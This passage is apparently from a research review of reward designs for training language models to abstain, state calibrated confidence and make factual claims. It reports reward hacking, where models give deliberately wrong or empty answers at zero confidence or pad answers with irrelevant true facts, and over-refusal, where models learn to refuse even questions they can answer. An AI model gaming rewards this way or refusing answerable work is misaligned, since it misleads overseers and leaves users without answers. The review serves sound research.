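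This reward has a different aim from the ternary one. On a problem with an answer, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so a model that can't solve the problem scores higher by guessing. Even a model with no chance of solving a problem should guess unless it thinks the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. This reward may teach a model to spot faulty questions, but it doesn't encourage the model to abstain when a question has an answer it doesn't know, such as a real person's birthday.

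Teaching the model to refuse also lowered its accuracy on answerable problems. A version trained without unanswerable problems got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, 10 points more than the full method, but refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. Prompting the untrained model with five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, achieved part of the full method's improvement in refusals, raising them from 9% to 59% of unanswerable problems.

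### When the evidence is missing

A question can also have an answer that isn't in the documents the model receives. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B for this case. For some questions, they replaced the relevant documents with irrelevant ones and rewarded the model for replying that it had no result.

Averaged over four test sets, correct refusals rose from 63% to 95%, but refusals when the relevant documents *were* present also rose, from 10% to 36%. Rajapakse and de Rijke then added a reward for reasoning that a ranking model scored as more relevant to the question than any single document. This reduced needless refusals to 28%, still nearly three times the original rate, and correct refusals fell to 90%. Needless refusals were highest, at 55%, on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require steps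 the documents don't spell out. The model may have learned to refuse whenever the documents didn't state the answer outright, a much cruder rule than refusing when the evidence is insufficient.

A search agent, a model that issues its own queries, may lack evidence only because it stopped looking. A binary reward is harmful here too. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose evidence had been deleted. Training the model to match reference answers cut its abstention rate on these questions from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

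Rewarding abstention, the obvious repair, can fail badly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. Under this scheme, the cut-off equals the abstention reward, so a reward of 0.05 should lead the model to abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Instead, it refused 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. With no reward for abstaining, it learned to answer 49% correctly. This is probably because a model that can't yet search well rarely earns anything by trying, while refusing is easy and earns a reward every time.

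Agents that first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model didn't collapse like this, even with an abstention reward of 0.8. Learning from examples first also changed the effect of adding unanswerable questions, the fix that worked for Song and colleagues in maths. When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training data, the agent that hadn't seen example searches refused 52% of test questions, while the one that had seen them refused under 2%.

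Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on the question. They first measure how often an existing version of the agent answers each training question correctly, and call this share *p*. The reward for abstaining is then 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.37 on a question the agent gets right 10% of the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. During training, they lower the reward when the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply, and raise it when it refuses less often. For agents that had learned from the example searches, the results were:

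| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adaptive reward had almost the same error rate as the fixed one and was 4 points more accurate, but it required an extra pass over the training data. It also gives the largest reward for abstaining where the model is weakest. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who ask about minority cultures or in less common languages could therefore get more refusals.

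### Why models learn to abstain too much

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-abstention to the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the model samples eight outputs for a hard question, and seven are wrong while one is "I don't know". If a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention's advantage is therefore 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38.

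Now suppose the developer worries about needless refusals and lowers the abstention's reward to −0.5. This halves the reward gap between abstaining and answering wrongly, but it also halves the standard deviation, so the advantage is still +2.65 and this update doesn't change. The same would be true at −0.99.

The size of the abstention reward does matter in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If one of the seven wrong answers had been correct, lowering the abstention's reward from 0 to −0.5 would reduce its advantage from about +0.90 to +0.28. But Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups push the model strongly toward "I don't know" before it has learned to find the right answers. Once it abstains on everything, all the rewards in a group are equal,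 so nothing pushes it back toward answering. They call this the "abstention trap", and Llama-3.1-8B fell into it completely with their smallest batch size.

KARL's remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole group of outputs sampled for a question. If any output in the group is correct, KARL assumes the model can answer the question, so a correct answer earns +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar by sampling 256 answers to each question before training, but it slightly worsened their results with the ternary reward, perhaps because the model's knowledge changed during training. KARL updates its estimate of what the model knows with every group.

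It also has two stages. In the first, half the data uses a binary reward, which gives abstentions no advantage over wrong answers and lets the model improve its accuracy. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward throughout. Using only binary rewards in the first stage doesn't work because the model stops abstaining, leaving no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, the percentages correct, wrong and abstained were:

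| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Binary reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL improved on the starting model in both accuracy and errors, while the fixed ternary reward did not improve both. Whether KARL scores higher than the fixed reward depends on λ, the penalty per error. For Llama, KARL scores higher if λ is below about 1.5 points. For Qwen, the threshold is about 0.75, so the fixed reward scores higher at one point per error, the penalty it used.

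Part of the explanation may be that KARL has a lower cut-off for answering built in. In a group with one abstention and seven answers that each have a 20% chance of being right, all seven answers are wrong about 21% of the time, and only then does the abstention earn +1. Answering instead of abstaining would earn +1 about as often, so the break-even point is near 20%, compared with 50% for the ternary reward. Some of the accuracy that KARL recovers may therefore come from allowing riskier answers rather than from escaping the trap.

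### Making the size of the penalty count

A more direct fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. He, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* to train one model that would follow whatever cut-off the user wrote in the prompt. Wu and others had earlier trained a model on many cut-offs, each with its matching penalty, but its hallucination rate hardly changed with the cut-off. He, He and colleagues argue that the division had removed the difference between cut-offs from most groups. Without the division, the lone abstention above gets an advantage of 0.875 when it earns 0 and 0.44 when it earns −0.5.

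A 90% target requires a penalty of 9, which can outweigh everything else the model is learning. He and colleagues therefore shrink all three rewards by the same factor as the target rises. For the 90% target, multiplying by 0.1 gives +0.1 for a correct answer, −0.9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which leaves the cut-off unchanged. They phase in this scaling during training because the larger penalties help the model learn to abstain early on.

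Raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the resulting Qwen3-4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. However, a model that followed the rule perfectly and judged its own chances accurately would get at least 90% of its answers right at the 90% target. This model fell about 9 points short, so the target doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

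Even without the division, large penalties can make a model refuse almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths problems. At first, 70% of the answers it gave were right. At that accuracy, an average attempt breaks even at a penalty of about 2.3. In one run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, but in two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering few problems or none. A good policy at a penalty of 9 would still answer the easiest problems. These models seem to have responded to the average problem, and learned to refuse in general before they learned which problems to refuse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a proof that penalised abstention can collapse into refusing everything.

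Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards for trying and cutting them once the model's success rate has risen. In a ternary reward, that would mean starting with a small λ and raising it as accuracy improves, much as KARL builds accuracy before it rewards abstention on all the data. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their schedule only on logic puzzles. One model trained this way remained at least 67% honest, while the same model trained on the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

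## Can a model be rewarded for stating how sure it is?

The rewards in the previous section train a model to choose between answering and abstaining. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't train this choice. They prove that, under certain conditions, penalising errors drives a model toward refusing every question, including those it can answer, while its average reward rises. They propose having the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. The developer rewards accurate confidence, and whoever deploys the model decides how confident it must be for users to see its answer.

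### How a penalty can lead to total refusal

Suppose a model answers a question with probability *a* and otherwise abstains. As in the previous section, answering scores *m* = *p*(1+λ) − λ on average, so the model's expected score is *a* × *m*. Training changes *a* through a logit *v*, an unbounded number that the model converts into a probability. The reward pushes *v* with a strength of

$$a(1-a)\,m$$

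and the KL penalty, which should keep the model near its starting value *v*₀, pulls it back with a strength of

$$\beta\,a(1-a)\,(v-v_0)$$

Both contain the factor *a*(1−*a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. So once a model has nearly stopped answering, the reward barely pushes it to resume, even on questions it knows the answer to, and the KL penalty barely pulls it back toward its old behaviour.

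If every question had its own *v*, this wouldn't matter much, because the reward would raise *v* from the start on any question worth answering. The collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average. The questions must share a bounded readout, where the model decides through a few common parameters with a limited range, so an update from one question changes its behaviour on others. The model must also be able to abstain during training.

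For example, a penalty of λ = 4.5 sets the cut-off at 82%. Suppose the model gets 25% of answers right on four-fifths of the training questions and 95% right on the rest. An average answer loses 3.1 points on the hard questions and gains 0.7 on the easy ones. Answering everything therefore scores about −2.4 per question, refusing everything scores 0, and the best policy, answering only the easy questions, scores about +0.15. The hard questions dominate the updates to the shared parameters, so the model moves toward refusing everything. A developer would see the average reward climb from −2.4 toward 0, which looks like success, even though the model has stopped answering the easy questions.

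The KL penalty is too weak to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. If a model starts out answering 88% of questions and switches to refusing all of them, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is less than 0.1 points, while refusing everything gains about 2 points. Measured in the opposite direction, which standard training doesn't do, the divergence grows without limit as the share of questions answered approaches zero, so it would keep the model answering some of the time.

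GRPO adds another problem, again because it divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, a right answer and a wrong one would get equal and opposite advantages, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, as if the penalty were 1. This happens only when answers are rare enough that most groups contain at most one. When answers are more common, the division changes the speed of training but not its direction. So on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a penalty of 4.5 should make it always abstain, but GRPO can leave it answering at a low rate that depends on the group size.

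Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a mix of hard and easy factual questions similar to the one above. They used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and tracked 500 questions the model knew well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1% in all three runs. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, because it still got about 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

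The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version had nearly stopped answering by the tenth update and stayed that way for about 6,000 more. It then recovered to a median of 100%, although the mean was only 65%.

These experiments used one family of models and a training mix built so that the models would lose points on average. The models also chose between answering and refusing with their first token, which is simpler than writing a refusal in their own words. Wei and colleagues' ternary reward produced no such collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this to its penalty of only 1 and to training data on which answering everything probably didn't lose points. That explanation fits the Llama model with documents, which was right slightly more often than wrong before training. It fits Qwen without documents less well, because that model started out wrong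 far more often than right yet still answered about a third of the questions after training. The collapse is therefore a real risk, but the theorem doesn't show how often developers will meet it. They can at least check the main condition in advance by calculating whether the starting model would score below zero if it answered every training question.

### Scoring a stated confidence

If the model must always answer, it can't earn an easy reward by refusing. It outputs an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The developer sets the minimum confidence for showing an answer only after training, and so no longer has to guess one penalty for wrong answers that suits every use. A crossword helper would show an answer with a stated confidence of 70%, while an application that needs 90% would replace it with "I don't know".

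The developer then needs a way to score *q*. Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

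Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with an ordinary reward for correctness. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column below gives the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

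| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 0.6 is best. In general, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, the true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so a calibrated model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If the model has no record of a person's birthday, the best confidence to state for a guessed date is about 0.3%, and almost any confidence cut-off would prevent the user from seeing that guess.

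### Some calibration rewards favour wrong answers

The correctness term is essential. If a developer rewards only a low Brier score, a calibrated answer with probability *p* of being right earns −*p*(1−*p*) on average. That is −0.24 at 60%, −0.09 at 10%, and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Below 50%, the model can raise its reward by making its answers worse and accurately reporting its lower confidence.

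Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer questions accurately and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It started giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. Applying the reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence avoided the collapse in accuracy, but left the model less well calibrated than RLCR did.

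Adding a reward for correctness doesn't repair every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1−*q*) for a wrong one. With 1 point added for a right answer, a calibrated answer with a 30% chance of being right earns on average

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns ln 1, which is 0. The model therefore scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong, unless its best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Under RLCR, the calibrated answer earns 0.09 and the deliberately wrong one earns 0. The results differ because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

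Damani and colleagues tested the two rules on a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also output −1, an invalid answer, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic reward, it learned to output −1 almost every time and got nothing right. Under RLCR, it got 34.4% right with good calibration. On real questions, the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR, so a flawed incentive may have little effect when the training questions give the model few chances to exploit it.

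Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They report that models can also exploit the reward selectively on practical datasets. This is harder to notice than a fall to zero accuracy. They also show that the Brier term is safe only if it counts no more than correctness. If it counts double, a calibrated answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer again earns more.

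### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the amount of evidence varied. The model reasoned about each question, gave an answer, analyzed what could be wrong, and stated its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so a large error in confidence kept its full weight.

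To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The "other tasks" are six sets of maths, science, factual and common-sense questions that the models were not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: correct | Other tasks: calibration error |
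|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR was nearly as accurate as the model trained with the binary reward and much better calibrated. However, the binary model was not trained to state its confidence, and it almost always gave 90% to 100%. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether an answer is right, is a tougher comparison. RLCR beat it by only a few points, but needed one model instead of two. On the other tasks, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

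Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the binary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from the RLCR model's output raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the output by more than half. The effect of RLCR also varied between models. It cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

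Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. A reward for abstaining trains the model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one cut-off, so the reward doesn't train it to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

Che and colleagues tested confidence reports on the same mix of questions that had made their models refuse everything. At the 82% cut-off, the share of well-known questions their small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model's share reached 98%, based on a single run.

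### One reward for every cut-off

RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried stating the cut-off in each prompt, as He and colleagues later did with more success. Wu and Liu's model largely ignored the cut-off and refused too often, even when the prompt allowed it to guess freely. They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all the cut-offs.

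For a cut-off *t*, they give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. A model that states confidence *q* counts as answering at every cut-off up to *q* and as abstaining at every stricter one. Averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and a wrong answer earns −*q*². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Stating 70% is therefore like agreeing to answer under every cut-off up to 70% and to abstain under the rest, without knowing which one applies.

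Tan and colleagues prove that this connection is general. Every reward that encourages both effort and accurate confidence, in their sense, is a weighted average over cut-offs, plus at most a fixed bonus for being right. The developer can choose the weights. If the original penalties of *t*/(1−*t*) are averaged without rescaling, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Stating the true probability is still optimal, but overstating it now lowers the expected reward more than understating it does. In their experiments, rewards of this kind tended to produce less confident models than the alternatives did. A developer who worries more about confident errors than needless doubt might prefer such a reward.

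Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with the averaged reward and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Compared with a binary reward, the averaged reward lowered the calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18 and raised accuracy slightly, from 36.1% to 39.5%. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.16 on the same problems and got 68% of them right.

The paper's abstract emphasises a different measure, on which another version of the small model scores 0.806 and GPT-5 scores 0.207. The measure is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of right to wrong answers rises when the model abstains below a confidence cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs. If the logarithms are natural, the small model's ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2. But GPT-5 started with far more right answers, so it would give about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, while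 the small model would give 1.4. The small model's higher score shows that training made its confidence more useful, but doesn't show that a user would get fewer errors from it than from GPT-5.

The training also carried over to factual questions, though incompletely. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe this as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31), but Grok's error was well below the small model's. The small model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence averaged close to 50%. At a cut-off of 90% this might do little harm, but many users would take 50% to mean that the model has some idea of the answer.

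### What can still go wrong

The argument for proper scoring rules assumes that training will find the best report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to sample. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but always states between 90% and 100%. The reward can favour 90% over 100%, but it can't teach the model to say 30%, because no sampled output states it. Granite had the same difficulty with "I don't know" on open-ended maths problems. Supervised examples with varied confidence might also help.

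RLCR also gives a weak incentive to improve on very hard questions. Under a binary reward, raising the chance of being right from 1% to 10% adds 0.09 to the expected score. Under RLCR, a calibrated model gains only about 0.01, because its expected reward is *p*². *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools such as search, notes that under RLCR a right answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, which is also the most a wrong answer can earn. The paper proposes a reward that always gives at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

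Che and colleagues also recommend, based on their theory, weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier term. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the calibrated model's expected reward becomes *p* + *p*², and the same improvement adds about 0.10. The extra weight doesn't change which confidence is best to report, but weighting right and wrong answers differently within the calibration term would. If the squared penalty were doubled for wrong answers, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by stating about 43%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* gives right and wrong answers separate calibration weights, so a developer who adopts its reward should keep them equal.

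It is also uncertain how well a model can express this information in words. Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal activations with a simple linear function instead of training the model to state it, so their experiments don't show that written confidence would improve as much. They cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and others, which found that the confidence models report follows their commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. RLCR trains written confidence and improves it, but its results on unfamiliar tasks don't rule out this problem.

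Finally, the training target is the chance of being *marked* correct. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference text exactly, so a well-trained model would report lower confidence in a true answer whose wording was likely to differ from the reference. If a language model did the grading and gave credit for vague answers, the trained model could instead learn to be vague and report high confidence.

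### Is a calibrated answer a justified one?

These methods show that developers can train calibration, one of the senses in which a model's answer might be justified. But a calibrated model may still have no grounds for a particular answer. The RLCR model got about 62% of the HotpotQA questions right. If it had stated 62% confidence for every answer, it would have had almost no calibration error, but users couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust. Its Brier score would have been about 0.24, compared with the 0.21 it actually scored and the 0.37 scored by the model trained with a binary reward. So stating a constant confidence could have achieved most of the improvement. The RLCR model also distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers. Given one of each, it gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

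Good calibration can also be a coincidence. All the models that Damani and colleagues tested got roughly 90% right on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The binary model looked well calibrated there because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. It stated the same confidence on harder questions, where it was badly overconfident.

The Brier score does encourage a model to go beyond this. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it states 60% for every question, it is calibrated on average and receives an average reward of 0.36 per question under RLCR. If it instead states 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, the average rises to 0.45. The reward therefore favours using any information that separates right answers from wrong ones, which brings the stated confidence closer to what a person would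 call a judgement about the evidence.

However, the information doesn't have to be evidence for the answer. A model might state 95% confidence when naming a capital city because it usually gets capitals right, even if it has no support for this one. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they took confidence from a critic, a second network that predicts during training whether an output will succeed. Its final predictions were the best calibrated of all the models they tested on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.06. But when a solution contained a mistake, the critic's confidence dropped only when the reasoning later ran into a contradiction, so it could predict failure without identifying the faulty step that caused it.

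The analyses that RLCR models write don't settle the matter either. On maths problems, Damani and colleagues found them generic, with little reference to specific steps in the solution, even though the model's calibration had improved a great deal. Training first on examples from DeepSeek-R1 produced better analyses. The resulting model was the best calibrated of those they trained on maths, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Warning against this in the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

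A well-calibrated 90% may be enough for someone deciding whether to act on an answer. One could argue that reliability is all the justification a model needs, since people trust a thermometer that is usually right without expecting it to give reasons, and *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* allows that a model can transmit knowledge in a similar way. But the 90% is less useful to a doctor whose patient is unlike those in the test data. It describes how often answers given with that confidence were right in the past, while the doctor needs to know whether this answer rests on something that applies to this patient. To get that kind of support, a developer must also reward sources or sound reasoning, because a model can earn the full calibration reward without providing either.

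## How can an answer with many claims be scored?

The rewards described so far treat an answer as right or wrong, which suits a question about a birthday. But a biography can contain thirty claims, some true and some invented, so a single verdict or stated confidence describes it badly. Developers therefore check each claim and combine the results into a reward. The rule for combining them matters because each common rule can give a high score to an answer that is of little use to the person who asked.

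### How claim-by-claim checking works

VeriScore, a tool for measuring factuality that researchers now also use as a reward, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and extracts the claims that someone could verify. From "Born in Leeds, she became a wonderful novelist", it would extract the birthplace and the profession and drop "wonderful".
2. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
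3. A language model compares each claim with its search results and marks it supported or not supported.
4. A formula turns the marks into a score.

FActScore, an older tool built for biographies, does much the same with Wikipedia as its source.

Scoring an answer this way is slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a VeriScore reward takes an average of 235 seconds, 33 searches and about 336,000 input tokens when the steps run one after another. Running them in parallel cuts the time to 11 seconds but doesn't reduce the number of searches. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of these scores, so the time and computation required have influenced several of the designs below.

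### Three ways to combine the marks

A hypothetical biography of a novelist makes ten claims, eight of them supported. The table shows three scores for this biography and for three variations on it. The first score is the share of claims that are supported. The second is the number of supported claims minus 0.6 for every claim made, supported or not. The third is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise.

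| Answer | Share supported | Supported, minus 0.6 per claim | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten claims | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Only the eight supported claims | 1.00 | 3.2 | 1 |
| One safe claim, "She was a novelist" | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The original plus ten true facts about publishing | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0 |

Every rule gives a higher score for removing the two errors. They differ in what else they encourage.

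Under the share rule, one safe sentence scores as well as eight useful claims. Adding a claim raises the expected share only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer, so the model scores highest by keeping only its surest claim. It can also offset its errors by adding easy facts, as in the last row.

The charge makes short answers less attractive. A supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including if its chance of being supported is above 60%. This is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 1.5 per error. But the charge also strongly encourages padding, and adding the facts about publishing triples the score.

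With all-or-nothing scoring, an answer passes only if every claim is right, so adding a claim can never raise its chance of passing. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-claim answer passes 35% of the time and a five-claim answer 59%. This rewards the model for making only safe claims, or none if an answer without claims also passes.

None of these formulas contains anything about whether a claim answers the question. The developer has to add that separately.

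### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* have support, it earns

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + w_d \log(1+S) + w_r \cdot \text{preferred}$$

where "preferred" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights *w*<sub>d</sub> and *w*<sub>r</sub> set the importance of detail and relevance. Adding 1 to *T* prevents division by zero, and it also means that a single safe claim earns only 0.5 on the first term, while eight supported claims earn 0.89.

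They trained Llama-3.1-8B, first on example answers and then with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The results below are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
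| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-and-detail reward does best here on the factual measures but has the worst win rate, because the model learned to add true general statements with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

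The relevance term largely fixed this, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that configuration as their main result. The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main model was trained with the detail term switched off.

### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole answer at once during training, without splitting it into claims. To compute its binary retrieval-augmented reward, a language model checks the answer against passages retrieved from stored web pages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise. Checking everything in one pass made training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

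They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on real user requests. With the binary reward, the share of wrong claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, the 39.3% reduction given in the paper's abstract. A VeriScore reward lowered the share to 40.6%, but it also cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, that score was 53.9. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, which a model can earn with vague or irrelevant statements. However, they don't mention a relevance term when describing their VeriScore baseline, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the full reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used.

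The binary reward does not by itself discourage abstaining. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. This corresponds to a cut-off of 100% in the earlier discussion of ternary rewards, and a model optimized only for this reward would never risk an answer. The KL penalty therefore has to keep the model answering. In one ablation, the model began giving brief, uninformative replies with a KL weight of 0.001, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The right weight probably depends on the model, since the main run on the larger model used 0.001.

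Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used an all-or-nothing reward without a KL penalty. Their reward does extract the claims, and subtracts up to 0.2 from answers with little information. The table compares what the two rewards removed. For Wang and colleagues' model, the number of correct claims is estimated as the average claim count times the share of claims that were correct.

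| Model and questions | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biographies (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies (Wang and colleagues) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact (Wang and colleagues) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, nearly all the claims the models dropped after training were false. On LongFact, a set of questions about many subjects, about 90% of the original claims were right, and the model dropped six true claims along with two false ones. All-or-nothing scoring therefore seems to work best where a model is least reliable. Wang and colleagues also found that their Qwen model refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions after training.

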